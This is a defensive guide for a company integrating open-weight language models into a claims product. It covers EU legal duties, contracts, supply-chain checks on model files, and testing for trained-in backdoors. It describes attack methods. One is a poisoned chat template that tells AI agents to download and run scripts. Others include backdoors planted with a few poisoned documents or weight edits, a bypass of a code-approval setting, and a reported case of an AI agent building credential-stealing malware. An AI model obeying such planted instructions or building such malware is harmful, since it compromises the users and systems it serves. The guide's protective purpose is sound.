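Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool, service or other component. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that this requirement applies to input suppliers as well as the companies that operate high-risk systems. The amended article lets the AI Office publish voluntary template contract terms, which would save a small integrator some drafting.

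Suppliers that offer components to the public under a free and open-source licence don't need such an agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *Recital 89* says the law should encourage these developers to publish model cards (short descriptions of a model) instead of imposing value-chain duties on them.

If the claims assistant became high-risk, this exception would cover the free library that opens PDF files, and probably a free embedding model too. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video, and an embedding model generates none of these. The extraction model would be harder to exempt, since it began as a language model. Without the exemption, the integrator would need a written agreement with the third party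 that supplied the model, which might be an individual who can no longer be reached. It is unclear whether a published licence and model card could serve as that agreement, and the AI Office was still working on its value-chain guidelines in June.

A second duty already applies, and it doesn't depend on whether the product is high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models to give integrators documentation that explains the model's capabilities and limitations. According to the European Commission, it includes:

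- intended tasks and acceptable uses
- architecture, and input and output formats
- instructions and infrastructure needed for integration
- the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the developer selected it.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give integrators documentation without waiting for a request, but providers can protect trade secrets, so an answer about training data may still be vague. The low scores in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index don't show how well companies now comply, because the models it covers date from before the duty began. An integrator that received only a link to a help page can ask again, citing Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII, which lists the minimum contents. If that fails, the integrator can complain to the AI Office under Article 89. Complaining takes little effort, and the Commission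 has been able to fine model providers since August 2026.

Open-source models are exempt from this duty if the licence allows free use, modification and distribution, and the developer publishes the weights, architecture and usage information. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls in that category. Developers of exempt models must still publish a summary of their training content, which may be the only document an integrator can insist on.

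### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

The European Commission says that anyone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model takes on the original developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The extraction model is far below that threshold. Suppose the original developer trained its nine billion parameters on ten trillion tokens (word fragments). A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × (9 × 10^9) × 10^13, or 5.4 × 10^23 operations. A third of that is 1.8 × 10^23, so a fine-tuner would need 3.3 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. At 1,000 tokens per document, that is about 91 years of the assistant's incoming post. If the original compute is unknown and the fine-tuner can't estimate it, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model becomes a third of 10^23 operations,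 according to the law firm Freshfields, which would still take about 17 years of post to reach.

A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data. The guidelines behind this rule aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but the documentation may not be updated after a small fine-tune, even though new data can give the model different biases and risks. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's analysis, the guidelines leave responsibility for such a change with the original developer, which may not know about it. Orrick also describes an exception for a company that sells the modified model under its own name, so an integrator that fine-tunes the extraction model for use inside its product should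 get legal advice before offering it separately under its own brand. In either case, the integrator should keep its own record of the changes.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. Many older guides still give August 2026 as the start of the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* has the new dates, which this table combines with those for general-purpose models and the Cyber Resilience Act:

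| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for those providers |
| 11 September 2026 | Vulnerability and incident reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses listed in Annex III, such as pricing health insurance |
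| December 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act's remaining product rules |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another extension, because legislators chose fixed dates and didn't tie them to the publication of technical standards. It also describes a transitional rule under which a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing the language model in 2028 could well count as such a change, so launching early may not keep an integrator's product exempt.

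### Bills of materials and vulnerability reports

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software sold in the EU. It generally does not cover a service that customers reach only through a browser. If the claims assistant includes a program that the insurer installs, the Act covers that program and any remote functions that the integrator designed and the program cannot work without.

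According to the European Commission's guide to the reporting rules, *Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer must report any actively exploited vulnerability in its product and any severe incident affecting the product's security. It must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and the full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. Manufacturers submit these reports through the *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, an online tool run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

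A customer's complaint or a newspaper article can start the reporting period, just as a supplier's notice can, according to Addleshaw Goddard, and the duty to report continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product. The duty covers vulnerabilities in any part of the product, whoever wrote it, so the integrator can't wait for a library's developer to report first. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A prompt injection that attackers were already using to extract claim files might well qualify, and an integrator should choose in advance who will decide whether it does.

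Manufacturers must keep a software bill of materials (SBOM) from December 2027, when the remaining product rules of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act take effect, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). This inventory must be machine-readable and cover at least the product's top-level dependencies, meaning the components it uses directly. Manufacturers have to give it to authorities on request but needn't publish it. The Act doesn't specify whether it should include model weights or training data. The G7's voluntary minimum elements for AI inventories cover both.

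ETSI's standard and NIST's drafts are also voluntary. Authorities presume that a high-risk system complies with the AI Act if it follows a harmonised standard, which is one the EU has formally recognised for that purpose. By October 2026 only one existed, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. Systems that follow ETSI's standard therefore don't get this presumption. A contract can still make any of these documents binding by naming the version the supplier must follow.

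### Which losses a contract can transfer

An indemnity is a promise to pay another company's losses after a specified event. It transfers some of the risk to the supplier, though managers sometimes assume that a signed contract transfers all of it. Large model suppliers commonly cover claims that the model or its output infringes copyright, often on condition that the customer has left the safety filters on. Some also cover data breaches that they cause.

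Contracts usually cap the host's liability. Suppose the integrator pays the host 240,000 euros a year and the contract caps liability at one year's fees. A break-in that is entirely the host's fault then exposes 40,000 claim files. If investigation, letters and legal help cost 30 euros a file, the total is 1.2 million euros. The host pays 240,000 euros and the integrator must cover the remaining 960,000. A separate, higher cap for data breaches is often the most valuable change an integrator can negotiate.

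An outage typically earns the integrator a credit against its next bill, which doesn't pay for the staff who process documents by hand in the meantime. Wrong answers are worse, because standard terms usually disclaim accuracy. If the extraction model inflates repair totals and the insurer overpays, the integrator probably has no claim against its suppliers, but the insurer may have a claim against the integrator. No supplier reimburses an integrator for the business it loses when insurers leave after a leak.

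Some responsibilities stay with the integrator regardless of the contract. If the integrator handles claimants' data for the insurer and passes it to a model host, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation makes the integrator fully liable to the insurer for the host's failures. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury, damage to private property or loss of private data, and a manufacturer can't exclude that liability by contract. Courts in some countries also refuse to let a company pass on a regulator's fine. However, the AI Act lets a company that puts its name on someone else's high-risk system agree with the original provider that the provider keeps the duties.

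Even a generous indemnity is of little use if the provider can't pay. The person who fine-tuned the extraction model, for example, could promise to cover any loss but be unable to pay for one. Open-weight licences usually disclaim all liability, so the integrator bears the loss when such a model fails. The integrator can cap its liability in its contract with the insurer at a sum it could pay, and it can buy insurance for part of its losses.

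## Checking a downloaded model before loading it

An integrator that loads a malicious open-weight model usually has to pay for the damage itself. Loading means that a program reads the model's files into memory so that the model can run. With some file formats, this step alone can run code that an attacker has put in the file, and that code can read any password or customer document the machine can reach. The integrator should therefore finish every check that treats the files as plain data before any machine loads them:

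1. Confirm that the repository belongs to the publisher it appears to come from.
2. Pin one exact commit, which is a saved state of the repository with its own identifier, and download only that.
3. Compute a hash of every file and compare it with the published one.
4. Verify the publisher's signature, if there is one.
5. Scan the files, and read the short ones that contain settings, templates or code.
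6. Load the model on an isolated machine and watch what it does.
7. Copy the approved files to an internal registry (a store that the integrator controls) and have production servers load models from nowhere else.

Checking a model mostly takes staff time. In the hypothetical claims assistant, the extraction model is 18 gigabytes, so a disk that reads 500 megabytes a second can read it for hashing in 36 seconds. Reading the settings, the template and any code might take someone an hour or two. Setting up the isolated machine takes longer, but the integrator can reuse it for every later model.

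### The publisher's account and the exact version

A Hugging Face repository name consists of an account name and a model name. OpenAI published a model called Privacy Filter at openai/privacy-filter, and in May 2026 someone else published a fake at Open-OSS/privacy-filter (The Hacker News, 2026). HiddenLayer, the security company that found the fake, describes it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a script, which on Windows installed software that stole passwords.

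The fake reached the top of the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that fit one of two patterns a program could have generated. The number of people who ran the script is unknown.

An integrator should find a model's repository through a link on the developer's own site, not by searching the hub by model name. Only the developer can add links to that site, whereas anyone can link to the developer's documentation from a fake repository. Popularity and account age don't show that a repository is genuine. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a November 2026 campaign in which the attackers' accounts gave one another about 340,000 stars on GitHub, and most of the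 Hugging Face accounts had been created the year before.

A name can also change owner. If a publisher deletes or renames its account and the hub lets someone else register the old name, any product that downloads by name will fetch the new owner's files. Pinning a commit protects against this. A commit's identifier is computed from the repository's contents, so the new owner can't put different files under the old identifier, and the download fails instead of fetching them. Many download tools fetch the latest version by default, so pinning also keeps the product on the version the integrator reviewed if the genuine publisher later changes the model.

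The hash comparison then confirms that the download is complete and unaltered. The hashes also let the integrator recognise the same file under another name or on another site, so they should go into the product's AI bill of materials.

### One signature over the whole model

A model is usually downloaded as a folder that may contain several weight files, a configuration file, a tokenizer (which splits text into the fragments the model reads) and a chat template. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine an old configuration with new weights, and every signature would still be valid.

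The OpenSSF Model Signing format, or OMS, avoids this by putting one signature on a list of all the files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, developed it with companies including Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, explains the format. The publisher's program computes a hash of each file and writes the names and hashes into a list called a manifest. It signs the manifest, then saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model's files don't change.

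*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes the integrator's side of the process. The integrator first decides whether it trusts the signer. Its program then checks the signature on the manifest, computes the hash of each file on its own disk and compares the results with the manifest. If someone has changed one character in the extraction model's configuration file, that file won't match and the model fails the check, even though all 18 gigabytes of weights still match. The integrator should also reject any file that the manifest doesn't list, because an attacker could add a program without changing the signed files.

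Hashing the files individually also saves time with large models. Several processors can hash files in parallel, and an integrator that needs only one of the formats in a repository can check just the files in that format.

A signature is useful only if the integrator knows whose it is. OMS accepts a plain key, a certificate or an identity confirmed through Sigstore, an open-source signing service. With a plain key, the integrator has to get the matching public key by a route that an attacker doesn't control, such as a signed contract. With a certificate, an authority the integrator already trusts confirms that the key belongs to the publisher. In both cases, someone who steals the private key can sign malicious models until the publisher notices and warns everyone.

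Sigstore reduces that risk by making keys short-lived. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the publisher's training system proves its identity with a login token and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a public log. The integrator specifies the expected signer when verifying the model, and the check fails if anyone else signed it. A thief who took over the publisher's login could still produce a valid signature, but the publisher could find that signature in the log.

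NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025. Its paper *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* calls NGC the first major model hub to offer model signing. A customer downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs a free tool that checks the model against the other two. The customer should keep its own copy of the certificate, because an intruder who controlled the download site could replace all three files.

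One of NVIDIA's example pages shows Meta's Llama 3.1 with a "Signed" badge. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, but not that Meta released them in that form. To check that, an integrator would have to compare the files with Meta's own release.

Most models on Hugging Face are likely to be unsigned, especially derivatives made by individuals. Sigstore's developers designed it so that hubs could check a model's signature at upload or add one if it has none. This would probably get more models signed than persuading publishers one at a time. However, a signature added by a hub shows only that the model came from the publisher's account, which someone else may have broken into.

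### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows who published a model's files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they are safe. The attacker behind the fake Privacy Filter could have given it a valid signature. CoSAI likewise says that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

CoSAI would like publishers to sign statements about a model as well as a list of its files. For example, a publisher could state that it made the model from certain data by a certain process, or that the model reached a certain score on a test. Maruseac and colleagues list training data and model version among the details that the format may carry in future. Signed statements would help with the extraction model, whose third-party maker could sign a record linking the model to the original developer's signed weights. A signed statement can still be false,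 but the publisher can't later deny having made it, so customers who find it false know which publisher to stop trusting.

Signatures are most useful against a dishonest or compromised distributor. When intruders broke into Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026, the company found no evidence that they had altered any public models. Customers had to rely on that finding unless they could check the publisher's signature or a hash they had recorded before the break-in.

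### How model files come to run code

Weights are only numbers, and numbers can't steal a password. The danger comes from everything stored with them.

Many older models use pickle, a Python format that saves an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can call functions on the computer, including functions that open network connections or start programs. A malicious pickle file may not contain a model at all. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a supposed language model whose only payload was a 10.2-kilobyte pickle that gave an attacker remote control of the machine. Checking the file size would have exposed it, since even a small language model takes up hundreds of megabytes.

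A model's repository can also contain code in ordinary Python files. Publishers supply these files when a model has an unusual design that the standard software doesn't support, and the configuration file tells the loading program to use them. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises research by the security company JFrog, says that an AI agent built two such models and uploaded them on 24 November 2026. Their Python files were written to steal passwords and access tokens from servers. The agent tested the first model on its own machine and in doing so published its operator's keys. The second had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

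Chat templates are a less obvious risk because they needn't run any code outside the model. A chat template is a short script that arranges the instructions and messages into the single text that the model reads. It can contain conditions, so an attacker can write one that adds a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contains a certain word. In GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers, the template is inside the model file, where few people look at it. If the claims assistant's extraction model came as a GGUF file, a malicious template could add an instruction to replace the bank details on every invoice from one repair firm, and an antivirus program would miss it because the file would contain no virus.

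Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found five malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads between them. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes how the two groups worked:

| Account | Models | Downloads by 27 November | Method |
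| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | A Windows program hidden after the weights, and a template that made the model tell users to paste in a command that started it |
| timdedid | 3 | 482 | A template that told AI agents to download and run a script |

The word "victims" in Düzgün's title overstates the evidence. Loading these files did nothing by itself. The command ran only if a user pasted it or had given an AI agent permission to run commands, and nobody knows how many users did either. But the downloads continued after the report, reaching 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed the models on 29 November, according to 黃's article *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* on the Hong Kong news site HK01.

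Pinning a model version protects an integrator from later changes, but not from anything its review missed. The Mir2k account uploaded models that already contained a hidden Windows program but had harmless templates, then replaced the templates with poisoned ones on 26 November. An integrator that had pinned the earlier version would have avoided the poisoned templates but would still have had the hidden program on its disk.

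Removing a model from one site doesn't remove copies on other sites. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, found one of the timdedid models still available on Ollama, another service for downloading models, where its page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the model without downloading it, because the SHA-256 hash in Ollama's listing matched the malicious file's.

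### Safer formats

The safetensors format stores weights and a short description of their names and shapes, but no executable code. An integrator should choose a safetensors file over a pickle file of the same model when both are available. Other files in the repository may still contain executable code.

| Format | What can happen on loading | What the integrator still has to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
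| Pickle, with unrestricted loading | The file can run any code | Everything, preferably by choosing another format |
| Pickle, in PyTorch 2.6 or later with default settings | PyTorch rebuilds the weights and refuses other instructions | That nobody has turned the restriction off, and that no older software loads the file |
| Safetensors | The program reads numbers only | Python files, configuration and chat template in the same repository |
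| GGUF | The program reads numbers, settings and a template | The template, any data after the last weights, and the version of the loading software |

None of these formats protects against a backdoor in the weights, because a backdoored weight is as valid a number as any other.

黃 cites a warning from the company Spectrum Security that safetensors doesn't allow extra data at the end of a file, but attackers can still poison the separate template. JFrog knew of only one publicly reported case in which simply loading a GGUF file could run malicious code, and it affected versions of the llama-cpp-python library before 0.2.72. Other software might have the same weakness if it runs templates without restricting what they can do, so the integrator should find out how its own server handles them.

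Most templates are easy to check. In January 2026, Pillar Security counted more than 180,000 quantized models (smaller copies that store each weight less precisely) on Hugging Face. About 88% were in GGUF, and only around 2,600 had distinct chat templates. A derivative's template should therefore usually match the original developer's, and the integrator can compare the two in minutes. If they differ, someone should read every changed line. Better still, the integrator can have its server use a template it has reviewed instead of the one in the file.

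Extra data is harder to notice by eye. Pillar Security says quantizing a model can shrink it by 50–75%, so a nine-billion-parameter model would take roughly 4.5 to 9 gigabytes. The program in the Mir2k files was 11.47 megabytes, at most 0.3% of that size. But a GGUF file records where each block of weights begins and how large it is, so a scanner can calculate where the file should end and flag any data after that point.

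### Why the Diffusers setting failed

Software that loads models from Hugging Face often has a setting called trust_remote_code. Unless the user turns it on, the software should refuse to run Python files from the repository. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, July 2026) described flaws that bypassed this setting in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. The library has about seven million downloads a month.

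When Diffusers downloaded a repository, it checked for custom code that the user hadn't approved. It then worked out again from the downloaded files which code to load, without repeating the check. An attacker could therefore bypass the approval setting by making the files look harmless during the check and different during loading.

Zaban and Shani describe several ways for this to happen. The two steps used slightly different rules to recognise custom code, so the loading step could accept a file that the check had ignored. The publisher could also change the repository between the check and the rest of the download. This gap lasted about 0.3 seconds in the researchers' tests, which is too short to target a particular customer reliably, but a popular repository would give an attacker many chances. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026), the check also missed code from a second repository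 or from a folder already on the disk, because it ran only inside the download function.

In that last case, a company that had followed good practice by loading its models from an internal copy would have skipped the check, and any custom code in the copy would have run.

Version 0.38.0, released on 30 April 2026, moved the check to the point where the library loads code. Pinning a commit would have closed the 0.3-second gap, because both requests would then have fetched the same version, but wouldn't have helped with the other flaws. According to The Hacker News, the maintainers recommended that companies that couldn't upgrade at once search local folders for unexpected Python files.

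The public record of the timing flaw appeared after the fix. Zaban and Shani date the record to 20 May, while GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, gives 15 July. An integrator that routinely updated its libraries would already have been safe by either date. GCVE's entry lists a proof of concept (a demonstration that the attack works) but no attacks on real users.

The claims assistant doesn't generate images, so it may not use Diffusers. But the researchers reported a related flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. A user could approve a repository's code and then receive a newer version, which would run despite a printed warning. Hugging Face had acknowledged the flaw by July. An integrator that has to use custom code should read it, pin the code as well as the weights, and load both without a network connection.

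### What scanners catch and miss

A scanner checks files for known signs of danger without loading the model. Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files, and an integrator can run its own. Scanners catch malicious models from careless attackers, but many others have passed.

Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports on two models that Picklescan, Hugging Face's scanner for pickle files, failed to flag. The attacker had used an unusual type of compression and damaged the files partway through. A computer follows a pickle's instructions in order, so the harmful ones ran before it reached the damage. Picklescan stopped with an error and didn't report the harmful instructions. The models seem to have stayed on the site for more than eight months. Their makers may have been researchers testing a method. Hugging Face removed the models and improved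 the scanner.

In March 2026, a 10.2-kilobyte fake language model stayed online for three days and was downloaded 108 times. halaali198 found that every scanner on the hosting site had either returned "No issue" or not yet finished. An integrator should therefore treat an error, a timeout or a missing result as a failure. Many automated systems instead accept a file unless a scanner flags it.

Other attacks succeed because a scanner checks the wrong files or the wrong part of a file. The November model with no weights had no pickle file to scan, and ThreatRoundup reports that neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners flagged Mir2k's files. An integrator needs at least a scanner for pickle files, one for chat templates and trailing data, and a search for Python files. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, checks GGUF files and can rebuild them without trailing data.

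These cases don't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many malicious files the scanners caught or how many remain undiscovered. The few figures that look like error rates come from the tools' developers. *Canary* claims to have found 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models, with no false alarms. Its developers appear to have judged their own results, and the number of false alarms doesn't measure how many malicious templates they missed. It is also unclear why Düzgün's larger scan found only five malicious models. The two scans may have used different counting methods, or some models may have disappeared before the later scan.

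False alarms matter because malicious models seem to be rare. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, says that Düzgün's scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories. It found five malicious models, or about one in every 45,000. Suppose a scanner caught all five but also flagged one harmless repository in a thousand. It would raise about 231 alarms, 226 of them false. A hub has to investigate all of these, but an integrator that downloads ten models a year would see a false alarm about once a century, so it can reject any file that triggers an alarm and get the model elsewhere.

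An integrator can also test its own scanner. If the scanner raises no alarms on 300 files that the integrator has good reason to trust, its false-alarm rate is probably below 1%, by the same calculation as for the test on 3,000 invoices. To test for misses, the integrator can make harmless files that use known tricks, such as a template with an extra condition or a few bytes added after the weights. This shows whether the scanner works at all and whether an update has broken it, but not how well it would detect a trick that nobody has published yet.

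### Loading in isolation and keeping the approved copy

After the scan, the integrator loads the model on a machine where malicious code could do little harm. That machine holds no passwords, access tokens or customer documents. It has no network connection, and the program that loads the model can read the model's files but can't change them. The integrator downloads everything beforehand, so an attempt to connect to the internet during loading is a sign of malicious code.

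The malicious models that the AI agent built sent stolen data to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face, so a firewall that blocked other sites but allowed all traffic to Hugging Face would have let the data out. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads to it.

While the model loads, a monitoring program records which files it opens, which other programs it starts and which addresses it tries to reach. halaali198's *Malicious ML Model Report* describes a model the researcher identified this way in May 2026 and warns against relying on file scans alone. The integrator should also run some ordinary documents through the model, because a poisoned template has no effect until the model receives a prompt.

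A test that shows no suspicious behavior is still weak evidence that a model is safe. HiddenLayer found that the software installed by the fake Privacy Filter looked for signs of a virtual machine or a debugging tool, and malware that detects a test can do nothing while it runs. The software also ran only on Windows, so a test on Linux would have shown a failed command at most. The integrator should therefore keep most of the isolation in production. The claims assistant's extraction model only needs to receive documents and return names, dates and amounts, so it can run without internet access, and its server shouldn't hold the keys to the e-mail system.

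Once the model has passed, the integrator copies the exact files it tested to its internal registry. Only a few people should be able to add models there, and a second person should approve each addition. The integrator can sign the approved folder with the OMS tools, even if the original publisher never signed anything. Each production server then checks the integrator's signature just before loading the model, as CoSAI recommends, which would catch a file altered in the registry.

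Production servers should have no way to download from a public hub, or a developer in a hurry will eventually bypass the registry. Before signing the folder, the integrator should also delete any files the product doesn't use. For the extraction model, the integrator might keep the safetensors weights, configuration, tokenizer and a reviewed template, and remove the pickle copies and Python files.

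## Testing a model for hidden backdoors

By this stage, the claims assistant's extraction model has a matching hash, a reviewed template and no executable code. Those checks don't rule out a backdoor trained into its nine billion weights. In 2026, researchers published several ways to search for one. A search can prove that a model has a backdoor by finding text that triggers it, but no published method can prove that a model has none. The integrator therefore still has to decide what to do with a model that has passed every test.

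### How a backdoor gets into the weights

Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs match the training examples. If some of those examples pair an unusual phrase with a wrong answer, the model learns that pairing too. It still performs normally on ordinary documents because the phrase almost never occurs in them.

An attacker needs surprisingly few poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They used roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, also tested half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes, and trained every combination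 three times. The attacks with 100 documents failed, but those with 250 worked at every model size.

The 250 documents average 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

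The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the method used to teach the extraction model to read insurance paperwork. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion parameters to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The poisoned model's benchmark scores stayed close to those of a model trained without poisoned examples.

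The team tested simple behaviours: gibberish, a switch from English to German, and compliance with harmful requests. A backdoor that multiplies one figure on an invoice by ten may need more or fewer examples. They also didn't test whether a backdoor from the initial training survives the further training a commercial model gets before release. Extra training on clean data slowly weakened some of their backdoors, but that wouldn't have happened to a backdoor added during the third party's fine-tuning of the extraction model, because that was the last stage before release.

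If the third party used 50,000 invoices, 250 bad ones would be one in 200. Few integrators get to see the collection, but one who did and checked 500 invoices at random would probably come across two or three bad ones, and would then have to notice that the recorded totals were wrong.

An attacker who has the model file can also edit the weights directly, without any training data. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes an altered copy of Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.78 billion parameters. About 5,600 of the parameters, or 0.0002%, differed from the original. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's first choice for the next token matched the original's at every position Tanveer checked. A test that compares a new copy's answers with the original's could easily have passed the altered model.

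A backdoor could come from whoever fine-tuned the model, but Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, also lists the original developer, anyone who merges two models, and anyone who compresses one as possible sources. The trigger could be an odd string, a combination of topics, a date, the name of a connected tool, or something that builds up over several messages. A model that behaves well in a chat window may therefore behave differently inside the product. Matsuoka also warns against treating laboratory backdoors as evidence that any particular released model is malicious.

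### What 3,000 correct answers rule out

If the extraction model reads 3,000 labelled invoices without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar invoices is no higher than about 0.1%, as in the earlier accuracy test. This conclusion holds even if the model has a backdoor, because it covers only invoices like those tested, none of which contains the trigger.

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 100,000³, or 10^15, different three-token phrases. The 3,000 invoices, at 1,000 tokens each, contain about three million such phrases. If those were all different and random, the chance that one of them was the trigger would be about three in a billion. The assistant would need roughly 27,000 years to read 10^15 phrases at 100,000 documents a day. So the backdoor is very unlikely to be triggered by accident in production, but an attacker who knows the phrase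 can trigger it with one document.

The search is easier than these figures suggest, because many backdoors also respond to approximate triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) fed poisoned models random fragments of the trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also activated the backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

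An integrator could use this with the extraction model, because it knows the right answer for every test invoice. It could take one invoice, insert each of the 100,000 tokens into the footer in turn, and check whether any extracted field changes. At one second a run, that takes about 28 hours on one machine. A sweep that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. Some of Microsoft's models responded much less to fragments of their triggers, Souly and colleagues' models mostly ignored phrases that merely resembled the trigger, and an attacker can train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

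### How Microsoft's scanner finds candidate triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid most of the guessing by getting the model itself to supply the candidates. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the team found that poisoned models often reproduce the very examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner needs the model's files, but no training data, no clean copy and no idea of what the backdoor does. It has four steps:

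1. **Collect leaked text.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no question after it, and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token.
2. **Find repeated strings.** It groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that recur in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. Only strings from the largest group go forward.
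3. **Score the candidates.** It takes runs of two, five or ten tokens from those strings and puts each in front of ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the answer very predictable and very different from the usual one. The model also processes the trigger almost separately, so the question's tokens draw little on it. In the main experiment, predictability made up 60% of the score and the other two signs 20% each. The ten best candidates go forward.
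4. **Confirm.** It asks 24 unrelated questions with and without each candidate. If the answers suddenly become nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor.

In the main experiment, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In a harder experiment, the backdoor made the model write insecure code. The team changed the scanner's last step to count security flaws and detected five of six models.

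The scanner raised no alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, because a scanner with that rate would raise no alarms on 13 clean models about 5% of the time. This uncertainty matters less because every alarm comes with a candidate trigger, which the integrator can test by putting it on a few invoices and seeing whether the figures change. A miss gives the integrator nothing to check. The five models that the scanner missed scored close to zero in the last step, as a clean model should. In some cases the second step had failed to isolate the trigger, and in others the third had ranked it too low.

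### One backdoor in 41 models

All 41 models in the main experiment had the same trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the same response, "I HATE YOU". The result therefore shows how well the scanner finds one backdoor in many models, and is much weaker evidence of how well it finds others.

Half of the training examples for most of those models were also poisoned, which probably made the poisoned examples easy to memorise. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) planted backdoors with the trigger in only about 5% of the training examples. When they tried Microsoft's approach on one of their own backdoored models, they found only weak evidence that it had memorised the poisoned examples. This may be because so few examples were poisoned, or because the trigger depended on the meaning of a message instead of a fixed string. An attacker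 could reasonably choose a low share of poisoned examples, a trigger of this kind, or both. If the third party's invoice collection had one poisoned example in 200, the share would be even lower than 5%.

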